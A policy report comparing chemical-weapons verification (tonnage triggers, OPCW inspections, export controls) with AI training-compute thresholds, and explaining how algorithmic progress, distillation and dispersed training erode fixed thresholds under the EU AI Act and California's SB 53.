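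The 2015 group wanted the OPCW to reassess which codes mattered most and to send more inspectors to the plants with those codes. This could greatly increase how often those plants are inspected. Suppose a hypothetical country has 400 lower-risk sites, 50 of them highly flexible, and receives 20 inspections a year. If the OPCW chose sites at random, it would visit each one about once in 20 years. If it reserved half the inspections for the flexible sites, it would visit each of those about once in five years and each of the others about once in 35. The change would require no extra inspectors and no extra paperwork from companies.

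This remedy rightly targets how easily somebody could convert a plant, and it covers flexible batch plants as well as flow plants. But it does nothing about plants below the declaration trigger, and its usefulness depends on the quality of the information available. A group code indicates roughly what a site makes but very little about its equipment.

The working group therefore advised the OPCW to use other sources, such as company websites, trade data and satellite images. It pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines many kinds of information to assess a country's whole nuclear programme. A more basic problem was that OPCW inspectors could check whether a declaration was correct, but the Convention gave them no way to check whether a government had declared every site it should. Open sources could reveal an undeclared plant, and so could visits to the national offices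 that collect the declarations. The group proposed that a country that agreed to such visits could receive fewer site inspections in return.

Politics is the main obstacle here too. Because inspections are capped, better software can only partly correct their uneven spread between countries. Under any definition of risk, some countries will also receive more inspectors than others. In 2025 Browne said that the Secretariat had begun to explore a more risk-based approach, but that member states did not agree on how to define risk or apply it to inspections.

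The OPCW's 2026 report recommends using AI tools to turn declarations into searchable data, with staff checking the results. It also suggests using AI to spot inconsistencies in the declarations. These tools should help with trade figures that don't match and with records in several languages. They will help less with the catch-all class of plants, whose declarations contain an address and a rough range of tonnages, because software can't find anomalies in details that nobody has submitted.

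### Training inspectors and taking samples

Inspectors on a site have to understand what they are looking at. Participants in the Zagreb workshop suggested that the OPCW could use training exercises for this. Training is the cheapest of the remedies, needs no change to the treaty and would help inspectors who are used to stirred tanks notice a flow reactor.

The OPCW has to keep repeating it, though, because its inspectors serve limited terms and new ones replace experienced ones every year. In 2026 the working group on AI recommended virtual reality exercises and simulated chemical plants, which would let inspectors practise on equipment they might rarely see in person. The recommendation covers production equipment in general. Given the Bergen and Zagreb warnings, a simulated plant with a flow line hidden among ordinary tanks would be an obvious exercise to include.

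Inspectors are harder to deceive when they take samples than when they only look. A chemical residue is the same whether it came from a microreactor or a large vessel, so wider sampling would avoid the problem of unfamiliar equipment. Making sampling routine on the 24-hour visits to lower-risk sites would require either longer visits or faster instruments. Faster instruments are easier to get, and the Board has repeatedly urged the OPCW to follow progress in small, portable devices.

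Inspectors also need reference data, because they identify a chemical by matching its measurements with those in a database. In 2015 the working group noted that all 37 of the OPCW's proficiency tests for laboratories had been limited to scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. It advised adding more unscheduled chemicals to the tests and the database, mainly to help investigations of chemical attacks. For routine inspections, part of the obstacle is commercial confidentiality, because an instrument that identifies everything in a pipe may reveal a company's recipe.

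The laboratories that support the inspectors are in fairly good shape. By November 2024 the OPCW had approved 30 laboratories in 25 countries to analyse environmental samples and 18 in 14 countries to analyse biomedical samples. In 2025 it reported that its own laboratory had a working facility to make small amounts of unscheduled chemicals. In 2026 the working group on AI suggested using software to predict the measurements an unfamiliar chemical would produce. If the predictions are accurate enough, inspectors could recognise a poison that is not yet in the database, which would address a larger weakness in verification than the one created by reactor size.

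### Using challenge inspections

Better routine inspections won't reveal a plant that a government hides. A challenge inspection could, but no government is publicly known to have requested one since the Convention took effect.

The OPCW says it is ready for such a mission, and its inspectors told the working group on AI that they hold regular exercises for it. The 2015 group had recommended practising with satellite images, and the Director-General's response included plans to combine them with maps and drone footage. These preparations help only once a government has requested a mission.

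States have often chosen less confrontational routes. The United Kingdom asked the OPCW for technical assistance after the Salisbury attack, and Ukraine has received several assistance visits. In Syria, the OPCW set up special teams to examine the government's declarations, establish whether attacks had occurred and identify those responsible. Each mission had its own legal basis, and none required one member state to demand entry to another's factory at twelve hours' notice.

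Assistance visits can't replace challenge inspections, however, because they need an invitation, which a government with a secret plant won't send. And the longer states go without using challenge inspections, the more any request will look like an extraordinary accusation. A few requests over minor doubts might make them seem more ordinary, but the first state to make one would risk a request in return.

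Small plants make this harder by leaving less evidence for a government to act on. The remedy is mostly better intelligence, which the OPCW does not control.

### Export controls on equipment

Another approach is to watch who buys the equipment. The Australia Group, an informal group of exporting states, was founded in 1985 after the use of chemical weapons in the Iran-Iraq War. It now has 42 countries and the European Union as members (Australia Group, 2026). They agree on common lists of chemicals and equipment, but each decides for itself whether to license an export. A company that wants to export a listed item has to apply for permission first, which gives officials a chance to ask who the customer is.

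The list covers reaction vessels larger than 100 litres and smaller than 20,000 litres, if they are made of certain materials. The lower limit suits batch vessels but is a poor guide to what a flow reactor can make.

The Australia Group heard a presentation on microreactors in June 2012. Its *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026), dated 12 March, still sets the reactor limit at 100 litres and has no separate entry for microreactors or other flow reactors. Members extended the reactor entry in 2017 to cover certain repair parts for glass-lined vessels, so they evidently had an opportunity to add flow reactors and didn't take it.

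The gap is narrower than the 100-litre figure suggests. Members have agreed that the export of a whole plant "on any scale" should be controlled if the plant is designed to make a chemical weapon or a listed precursor. The list also covers storage tanks above 100 litres, and tanks make up most of the volume of a flow plant. Even with both rules, officials might still miss a general-purpose flow reactor sold on its own.

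Lowering the limit would heavily burden ordinary trade. Glass is one of the listed materials, so a list with no lower limit would in principle require a licence for a laboratory flask. Flow reactors are also standard equipment in drug research. An entry based on throughput would be more precise, because it could cover production equipment and exempt most laboratory models. Officials would still need to distinguish ordinary drug companies from fronts, and they would have many more applications to check.

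The Group's secretariat says in the WTO's *International export regulations and controls* that its work doesn't hinder legitimate trade and makes some of it possible by creating trust. This is the Group's own assessment, and exporters waiting for licences might disagree. The list exempts equipment specially designed for civil uses such as food processing, if its design makes it unsuitable for weapons work. But modular flow reactors are sold for their adaptability, so many models probably wouldn't qualify.

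A new entry would also have less effect now than it would have had in 2012. Equipment makers have been expanding in China, which has its own export controls but isn't a member of the Group. People can also 3D-print small reactors, and a design file is much harder to stop at a border than a steel vessel. Members discussed the risks of emerging technologies at their June 2026 meeting in Paris (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, 2026).

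Some customers may not need to buy any equipment, because "cloud laboratories" carry out experiments for people who send instructions over the internet. The OPCW's 2026 report cites a count of 15 organisations that offer this, and warns that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may then reveal only part of what is happening. The report discusses identity checks on customers and software that blocks requests for prohibited chemicals. It recommends that the OPCW monitor automated laboratories and help governments recognise signs of misuse. These laboratories are built for experiments, not bulk production, so such checks would be more useful against somebody developing a poison or planning a small attack than against a state that wants tonnes.

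## How does algorithmic progress weaken a fixed training-compute threshold?

Some AI laws use a fixed amount of training compute to decide which developers have duties, much as the Convention uses tonnage triggers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and California's is 10²⁶.

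These thresholds stay fixed while training methods improve. Better methods let a developer match last year's best model with fewer operations, and eventually with fewer than the threshold. How quickly a threshold weakens depends mostly on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, which is the usual name for how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Published estimates of that growth differ a good deal.

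### Why laws count operations

A regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, but a developer can estimate its training compute before starting. For language models the standard approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*N* is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, that it uses for each piece of text. *D* is the number of pieces of text, called tokens, that it trains on. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters active for each, and it chose both figures in advance. Together they come to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

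Outsiders can make a rougher estimate by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A data centre of that size is hard to hide, and a cloud company that rents one out has records of who used it.

Compute has also been a fairly good guide to how capable a model will be. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that a model's training loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls predictably as developers increase its size, data and compute. The relationship is a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by about the same proportion. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that researchers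 can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training.

But each such curve describes one set of methods. When researchers improve the model's design or its data, they get a new curve with a lower loss at the same compute. A compute threshold set in law therefore corresponds to a fixed level of capability only while methods stay the same.

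### The thresholds and who can change them

Only the first two thresholds in this table were in force in early December 2026.

| Law | Threshold | Status | Main duties | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties began in August 2025 | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect it from theft | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety information and report critical incidents | State legislature |
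| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Presumably the state legislature |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 | Tell the government about training, security and safety tests | Secretary of Commerce |

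The EU threshold is the most flexible. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", but its developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if other evidence suggests that it's equally powerful. And it can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects, normally within three months. The article lists algorithmic improvements as one reason to do this.

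According to the National Law Review, California's law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a "large frontier developer" as one whose revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The operations count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the developer rewards good results. The duties are mainly public reporting about capabilities, uses, risks and incidents, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, submit confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

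The threshold itself is harder to change. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. But the department can only make recommendations to the legislature. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. A California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of that power among several changes that narrowed the bill in response to opponents.

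Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to consider more than capability when it makes its recommendations, including the thresholds used in federal law and international standards. It also favours simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Training compute does well on all of these, so the department will probably find it easier to recommend a different number of operations than a different kind of test.

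Other states have followed California. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and later amendments brought it close to SB 53. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American think tank AEI.

### The arithmetic of erosion

Suppose that reaching some level of capability takes *C* operations today, and that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, the same capability takes:

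C(t) = C / gᵗ

The two widely used estimates of *g* both come mainly from researchers connected with Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that compute needs halved about every eight months, which makes *g* about 2.8. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) put it at about 6. The table applies both estimates to a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations.

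| Years later | Compute needed if *g* = 6 | Compute needed if it halves every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |

Compute needs fall tenfold in log 10 / log *g* years, which is about 15 months at the faster rate and 27 months at the slower one. At either rate, in not much more than two years a developer could build a model equal to one that had just crossed California's threshold while staying below both that threshold and the EU's.

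The formula also shows how much more capable a model just under the threshold becomes over time. President Biden signed the US executive order on 30 October 2023, a little over three years ago. At *g* = 6, a model trained today with just under 10²⁶ operations would have taken about 2.6 × 10²⁸ with the methods of 2023, or 260 times the threshold. At the slower rate the multiple is about 25. Both rates imply an increase, but the estimates of its size differ tenfold after only three years.

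Each year, cheaper chips and bigger budgets let more companies afford 10²⁶ operations, so the number of models above the threshold can rise even as algorithmic progress lets developers train equally capable models below it. The rising count could easily mislead a regulator. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, treats California's yearly review as a safeguard against "scope creep", in which growing investment brings in more and more developers. The natural remedy for scope creep is to raise the threshold, but the same review also has to deal with erosion, which calls for lowering it.

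Whether lawmakers should lower or raise the threshold depends on what the law is for. If they think a particular capability is dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, they need to lower the threshold as the compute needed for that capability falls. If they only want to watch the few most advanced models, they may need to raise it. SB 53 mostly aims at the most advanced models, since its updating clause requires the department to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". But the legislature also accepts in its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

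### How fast is efficiency growing?

Developers rarely train the same model with old and new methods to compare them, so researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency from models that different companies built at different times.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 language-model evaluations from 2012 to 2023, which measured how well models predicted the same standard collections of text. They fitted an equation relating each model's loss to its size, training data and date, then treated the improvement associated with the date as algorithmic progress. Their eight-month estimate for the halving time had a range of 5 to 14 months. With that range, the formula gives 17 to 47 months for a tenfold fall.

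Predicting text is some way removed from what regulators worry about, and the data end in 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues used benchmarks instead, which are standard tests of skills like mathematics and programming. The difficulty is that benchmarks go out of date quickly, so a 2021 model and a 2025 model may have hardly any tests in common. They solved this with a version of item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts models and tests on a single scale. An online explainer, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes how the same approach tolerates missing results. In outline, the expected score is:

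score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

Here *c* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because each model shares some benchmarks with others, the equations together place all the models on one scale, and two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through a third that shares benchmarks with both. The researchers could then look for newer models that matched older ones in capability and compare their training compute.

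That method gave the sixfold estimate. It is a closer measure of the skills that matter than text prediction is, but it depends on knowing how much compute each model used, which companies seldom publish. If outsiders have been overestimating the compute of recent models, the true rate of progress is higher than estimated. Developers also tune their models for popular benchmarks, which would make the estimate too high.

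A single pair of models gives a rough check on the older estimate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. DeepSeek released V3 21 months later, having used less than a sixth as much. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, V3 scored 88.5 per cent and the original GPT-4 scored 86.4. If V3 was at least as capable overall, efficiency grew by a factor of at least 2.9 a year, which is close to the older estimate. Growth could have been much faster, since V3 was better at programming and mathematics by a wider margin. This erosion has a legal effect, because GPT-4 is above the EU's threshold and V3 is below it.

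### Gains that depend on scale

The formula assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every size. Earlier work implied that algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested the formula's assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time to see how much each had helped. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other research that other innovations would add less than another tenfold. That left more than 99 per cent of the supposed 22,000-fold improvement unexplained.

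Comparing models at several sizes closed most of the gap. The biggest single advance of the period was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. By accounting for this and extrapolating to large models, the researchers could explain a 6,930-fold gain. They also found that progress for small models had been much slower than people assumed.

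A new training method whose performance improves more steeply with compute saves a larger factor of compute at larger scales. Suppose two methods perform equally at 10¹⁸ operations, but the new one's loss falls 10 per cent faster on a logarithmic scale, a figure invented for illustration. The new method's saving at compute *C* is then (C / 10¹⁸)^0.1, which is a factor of 3.2 at 10²³ operations and 6.3 at 10²⁶. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives another made-up example. "Mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each token, might improve efficiency by 1.1 times at 10²⁰ operations and by 4 times at 10²⁵.

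Algorithmic progress erodes a threshold by letting smaller new models match large old ones. An improvement that saves a factor of six on a run of 10²⁶ operations may save less on a run of 10²⁴. The later rows of the erosion table are therefore the least reliable, and the figure of 4.6 × 10²³ after three years is probably too low if much of recent progress depended on scale. The first tenfold fall, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, is more reliable because both sizes are large enough for most of these methods to work well. It also matters most for the laws now in force.

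### Compute that the thresholds miss

A developer can also get more out of a finished model, without adding to its training compute, by letting it work longer on each question. The model might write out a long chain of reasoning, or make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem 10 per cent of the time, and a program can check the answers. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

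Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, looked at several techniques of this kind and estimated that developers could often cut training compute about tenfold by using somewhat more than ten times as much compute to run the model. The trade works best where answers are easy to check, as in programming and mathematics. The extra compute costs money every time somebody asks a question, so the trade suits an attacker with one important target better than a company with millions of customers.

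Reinforcement learning has also weakened the link between training compute and capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical pretraining losses, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) takes these figures from Kaplan's post, which attributes the gains to large-scale reinforcement learning. California's threshold counts the operations used in reinforcement learning, but if they add much more capability per operation than pretraining does, the total is a worse guide to capability than it was when pretraining used nearly all the compute.

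A developer can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its R1 reasoning model, to train several smaller models that other companies had already released. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. By the 6 × N × D rule, its original training by the Chinese company Alibaba had taken about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and DeepSeek's extra training added a tiny fraction of that. The smaller model's total doesn't include the compute used to train R1, which was much greater than the compute for the extra training.

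Lawmakers have noticed that distillation can weaken a threshold. A recital to the EU AI Act counts the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic data toward the total. That should cover a company that distils its own models, but it's less clear how it would apply to one that collects answers from a competitor's chatbot. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 treated a distilled copy of a frontier model as a frontier model if the compute used to make it had cost more than $5 million. A distillation run as cheap as DeepSeek's would have fallen far below that amount.

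### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) concede much of this in *Training Compute Thresholds*, the best-known defence of compute thresholds. They call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and argue that nobody should use it alone to decide what safety measures a model needs. They recommend it as an inexpensive initial filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine what happened next. They also expect regulators to update the threshold and add other measures over time.

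A filter of this sort can catch many harmless models without doing much damage, since their developers only do some unnecessary testing. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, and this becomes more likely as the threshold erodes. Anyone defending the threshold therefore needs some reason to think that dangerous models will mostly be above it, at least at first.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of better efficiency. More developers can reach any given level of capability (the access effect), but every developer also gets more from the compute it already has (the performance effect). If one company can afford 10²⁷ operations and another 10²⁵, and both become six times more efficient, the first still has a hundredfold advantage and will therefore usually reach new capabilities first.

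On this view a threshold gives governments a warning period. The biggest developers discover a dangerous capability while they are above the line and obliged to report on it. Smaller ones reach the same capability below the line some time later, and in between society can prepare. The erosion formula gives the length of that period, which is the time it takes for compute needs to fall from where the capability first appeared to the threshold:

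| Compute when the capability first appears | Warning at a 10²⁶ threshold if *g* = 6 | If compute needs halve every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 15 months | 27 months |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 7 months | 13 months |
| 10²⁶ or less | None | None |

So the defence holds only if the leading developers are well above the threshold and efficiency gains reach everyone at about the same time. A company that keeps a better method to itself can overtake a rival that has far more compute, and Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument offers no way to anticipate this.

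### Hooker's criticism

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, rejected the approach more thoroughly in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She concluded that the thresholds, as governments had implemented them, were shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for anyone to know which abilities will appear at which scale.

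Part of the evidence is a list of small models that beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from the United Arab Emirates released seven months earlier with 22 times as many parameters. The gap in training compute, which is what matters for a compute threshold, is only about fivefold because Meta trained the smaller model on far more text. The 6 × N × D rule gives 7 × 10²³ operations for Llama, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and 4 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, trained on 3.5 trillion. A fivefold gap is still more than either estimate of *g* would predict for seven months, though Falcon may have been an inefficient model for its time.

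Hooker's stronger point is that no experiment had shown that serious risks began at 10²⁶ operations rather than at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷. In October 2023 no known model had used 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold conveniently exempted every existing product. Algorithmic progress makes this problem worse, because even a threshold that happened to be right in 2023 would be wrong by now.

Heim and Koessler could accept most of that and still disagree about the remedy. A government that waits for a reliable measure of risk has no early filter in the meantime, and capability tests come too late for a developer to know before training whether the law will apply. The two sides disagree about how bad a filter can get before it does more harm than good by reassuring people. In 2024 neither side had much data on the leading models, because the companies kept their training compute secret.

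### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took considerably fewer. Kaplan repeated this the same day in the post on measuring capabilities. McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used, and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

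This is a serious problem for the filter defence. A leader was itself below the line, so a 10²⁶ threshold gave no warning for those models. Most discussions of erosion are about followers catching up below the line a year or two after the leaders have crossed it. The performance effect didn't prevent a leader from being below the line, presumably because Anthropic's methods were better than its competitors' and it didn't share them. McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers.

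Some leading models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have exceeded that figure. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods from 2026 could reproduce it with a third of that. If this is roughly right, the filter worked for Anthropic's most powerful model, but an equivalent could now be built right at the threshold. According to a clarification from McCandlish relayed in the thread, the figures include reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, so the low totals aren't the result of leaving out a large part of the work.

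A developer can still be covered by SB 53 when one of its models falls below the line. Under the definition on the California Department of Technology's page *transparency in frontier ai act*, one run above 10²⁶ makes a company a frontier developer, and Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million. But the main reporting duties apply to frontier models, so a company could have a published safety framework and still have no legal duty to report an incident involving a model under the threshold. McCandlish said that reliance on the 10²⁶ line had left one such incident, connected with Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, outside the rules.

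The lost reports matter because SB 53 is largely a law for gathering evidence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's purpose as generating information about AI risks to inform later policies. If some of the most advanced models fall below the compute threshold, legislators will draw conclusions from an incomplete sample, and the missing models will tend to be the most efficient ones.

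Anthropic had supported SB 53 and its threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish acknowledged that this would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, since more Claude models would come under the law, and called that reasonable. The change would also match the EU's threshold. McCandlish also argued that regulators should consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, not only the size of single training runs.

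A tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about 15 months of algorithmic progress at *g* = 6. If California's legislature adopted a threshold of 10²⁵ operations during 2027 and it took effect on 1 January 2028, about 13 of those months would already have passed since the disclosure. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then need about 1.5 × 10²⁵, and it would fall below the new threshold about two months later. At the slower rate, it would stay above the threshold until early 2029.

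Both dates assume that *g* stays constant. McCandlish expects algorithmic progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research, even if developers don't train on a much larger scale. If efficiency grew twentyfold a year, compute needs would fall tenfold in about nine months, and a threshold that a legislature updated once a year would be more than ten times too high by each update.

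## How far does the chemical case carry over to AI?

People who design AI treaties often study the OPCW, partly because they have few other examples of international inspection. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts only two major non-nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a now-defunct treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

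### Published comparisons

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing tonnage triggers with compute thresholds. It proposes a "pause button", a system of hardware controls, chip tracking and licences that would stop AI training above a set amount of compute. It calls the Convention's control of precursors "a strong analogy for compute governance", because regulating an ingredient may be more practical than regulating what people make from it. It also warns that better algorithms will soon make any fixed threshold obsolete, but doesn't connect this to the Convention's tonnage triggers.

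*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies the OPCW alongside four other security arrangements. One of its lessons is that agreements have to adapt to technical change, but its examples are hypersonic missiles and synthetic biology, not the chemical industry. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) borrows more directly, modelling its challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work towards superhuman AI.

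*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and proposes an AI inspectorate whose institutional design follows the OPCW's. The paper argues that the analogy has three weaknesses. First, OPCW and nuclear inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Second, AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, while the Convention's 1997 procedures still largely work. Third, sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

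That last contrast is overstated. The proper counterpart of a data centre is a multipurpose chemical plant, which can make medicines or poisons, and governments have declared thousands of plants under the Convention because they could be misused. The point about pay seems more serious, because the OPCW already loses experienced inspectors when they reach its limit on length of service.

The OPCW is also an unusually favorable precedent, because a dangerous technology doesn't automatically get strong inspections. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University scored treaties by how intensively their members verify them. High-risk treaties scored about 14 points more on average than low-risk ones, but the Biological Weapons Convention was among the low scorers.

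Nobody seems to have published the narrower comparison between small chemical plants below a tonnage trigger and efficient AI models below a compute threshold. The comparison still needs to be tested and is not an accepted view in either field.

### What the cases share

Lawmakers in both fields wanted to regulate danger, which is hard to measure, so they chose something they could count. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds are sharp. A useful threshold is therefore a compromise between what lawmakers care about and what anyone can measure.

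The thresholds in both fields are round numbers, and no published experiment showed that danger begins at 30 tonnes or at 10²⁶ operations. Both are written into legal texts that change more slowly than the technology. In both fields, some of the activity that worries people also falls below the threshold, such as a plant making 25 tonnes a year of a Schedule 3 chemical, or a company using little compute to train a small model on a larger one's answers.

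### A tonne and an operation

The chemical triggers are mostly based on output, so they cover the same tonnage whatever equipment made it, and a better reactor doesn't change what a tonne of a chemical can do. But a compute threshold is based on an input, the number of operations used in training, and each operation yields more capability as training methods improve.

Algorithmic progress is therefore more like an increase in an agent's toxicity than a reduction in reactor size. Suppose every Schedule 3 chemical became six times more toxic each year, matching the faster estimate of algorithmic progress. To cover the same potential harm, a 30-tonne trigger would have to fall to 5 tonnes after one year and about 140 kilograms after three, so triggers fixed in 1997 would have been useless within a few years.

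A chemical's toxicity does not change, so the Convention can deal with potency through lists. Its declaration trigger is 1 kilogram for BZ and 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals, and governments added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 when they became a concern. The rescinded US executive order similarly set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But lists work only for dangers that lawmakers can name. Better training methods get more capability from each operation across many kinds of model at once, so there is no single entry to add to a list.

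The Convention has one trigger that counts an input. The trigger for Schedule 2 chemicals covers consumption as well as production, so a factory can exceed it by consuming enough of a precursor. Engineers can weaken such a trigger by getting more product from each tonne of precursor, but chemistry limits the gain. A process that turns 60 per cent of the precursor into product can improve to 100 per cent at most, a factor of about 1.7. By both main estimates, algorithmic progress improves efficiency by more than that in a single year, and nobody knows its limit.

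A reaction also uses up its precursor, while a chip can start a new training run as soon as it finishes the last one. Al Ramiah and colleagues' analogy with precursors is therefore a good argument for tracking chips, but a much weaker one for a fixed limit on operations.

### Smaller and scattered hardware

Training on smaller or more dispersed hardware is the better match for a microreactor. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) describes current governance as built for a "Big Compute" world, in which companies train models on large clusters that governments can track. It lists five developments that undermine this assumption, including small models, openly released models and decentralised training.

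Spreading a training run across many sites does not change its legal position, just as shrinking a chemical production line to bench size does not change the line's. A threshold on total training compute includes every operation, whether the ten thousand chips performing them are in one building or fifty. The concern is that a dispersed run could go undetected.

AI hardware can't shrink the way a reactor can. A flow reactor can be far smaller than a batch vessel partly because workers don't have to stop to fill, heat and clean it between batches. Chips have much less idle time to recover. Scher and colleagues assume that a well-run cluster already uses half its chips' theoretical speed, so perfect use would only double its output.

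Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, two years to perform 10²⁴ and 200 years to perform 10²⁶. Finishing the 10²⁶ run in 100 days would take about 11,700 chips, or 730 sites with 16 chips each. They think intelligence agencies could probably find a single data centre of around 10,000 chips. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that sites with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find.

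Better algorithms make it easier to hide a training run. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the model that took 11,700 chips would need about 1,900 after one year and 320 after two. The chemical equivalent would be an agent that became more toxic while the plant needed to make it also got smaller, and no one has reported such a change year after year. The microreactor comparison therefore covers only half of the AI problem, the shrinking of equipment, which is probably slower than the improvement in algorithms.

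### Differences that affect the rules

| | Chemical triggers | Compute thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | The same triggers since 1997, with flow equipment spreading over decades | Compute for a given capability falls tenfold in roughly 15 to 27 months |
| Below the line | Chemical weapons remain illegal in any amount | Most of the duties don't apply |
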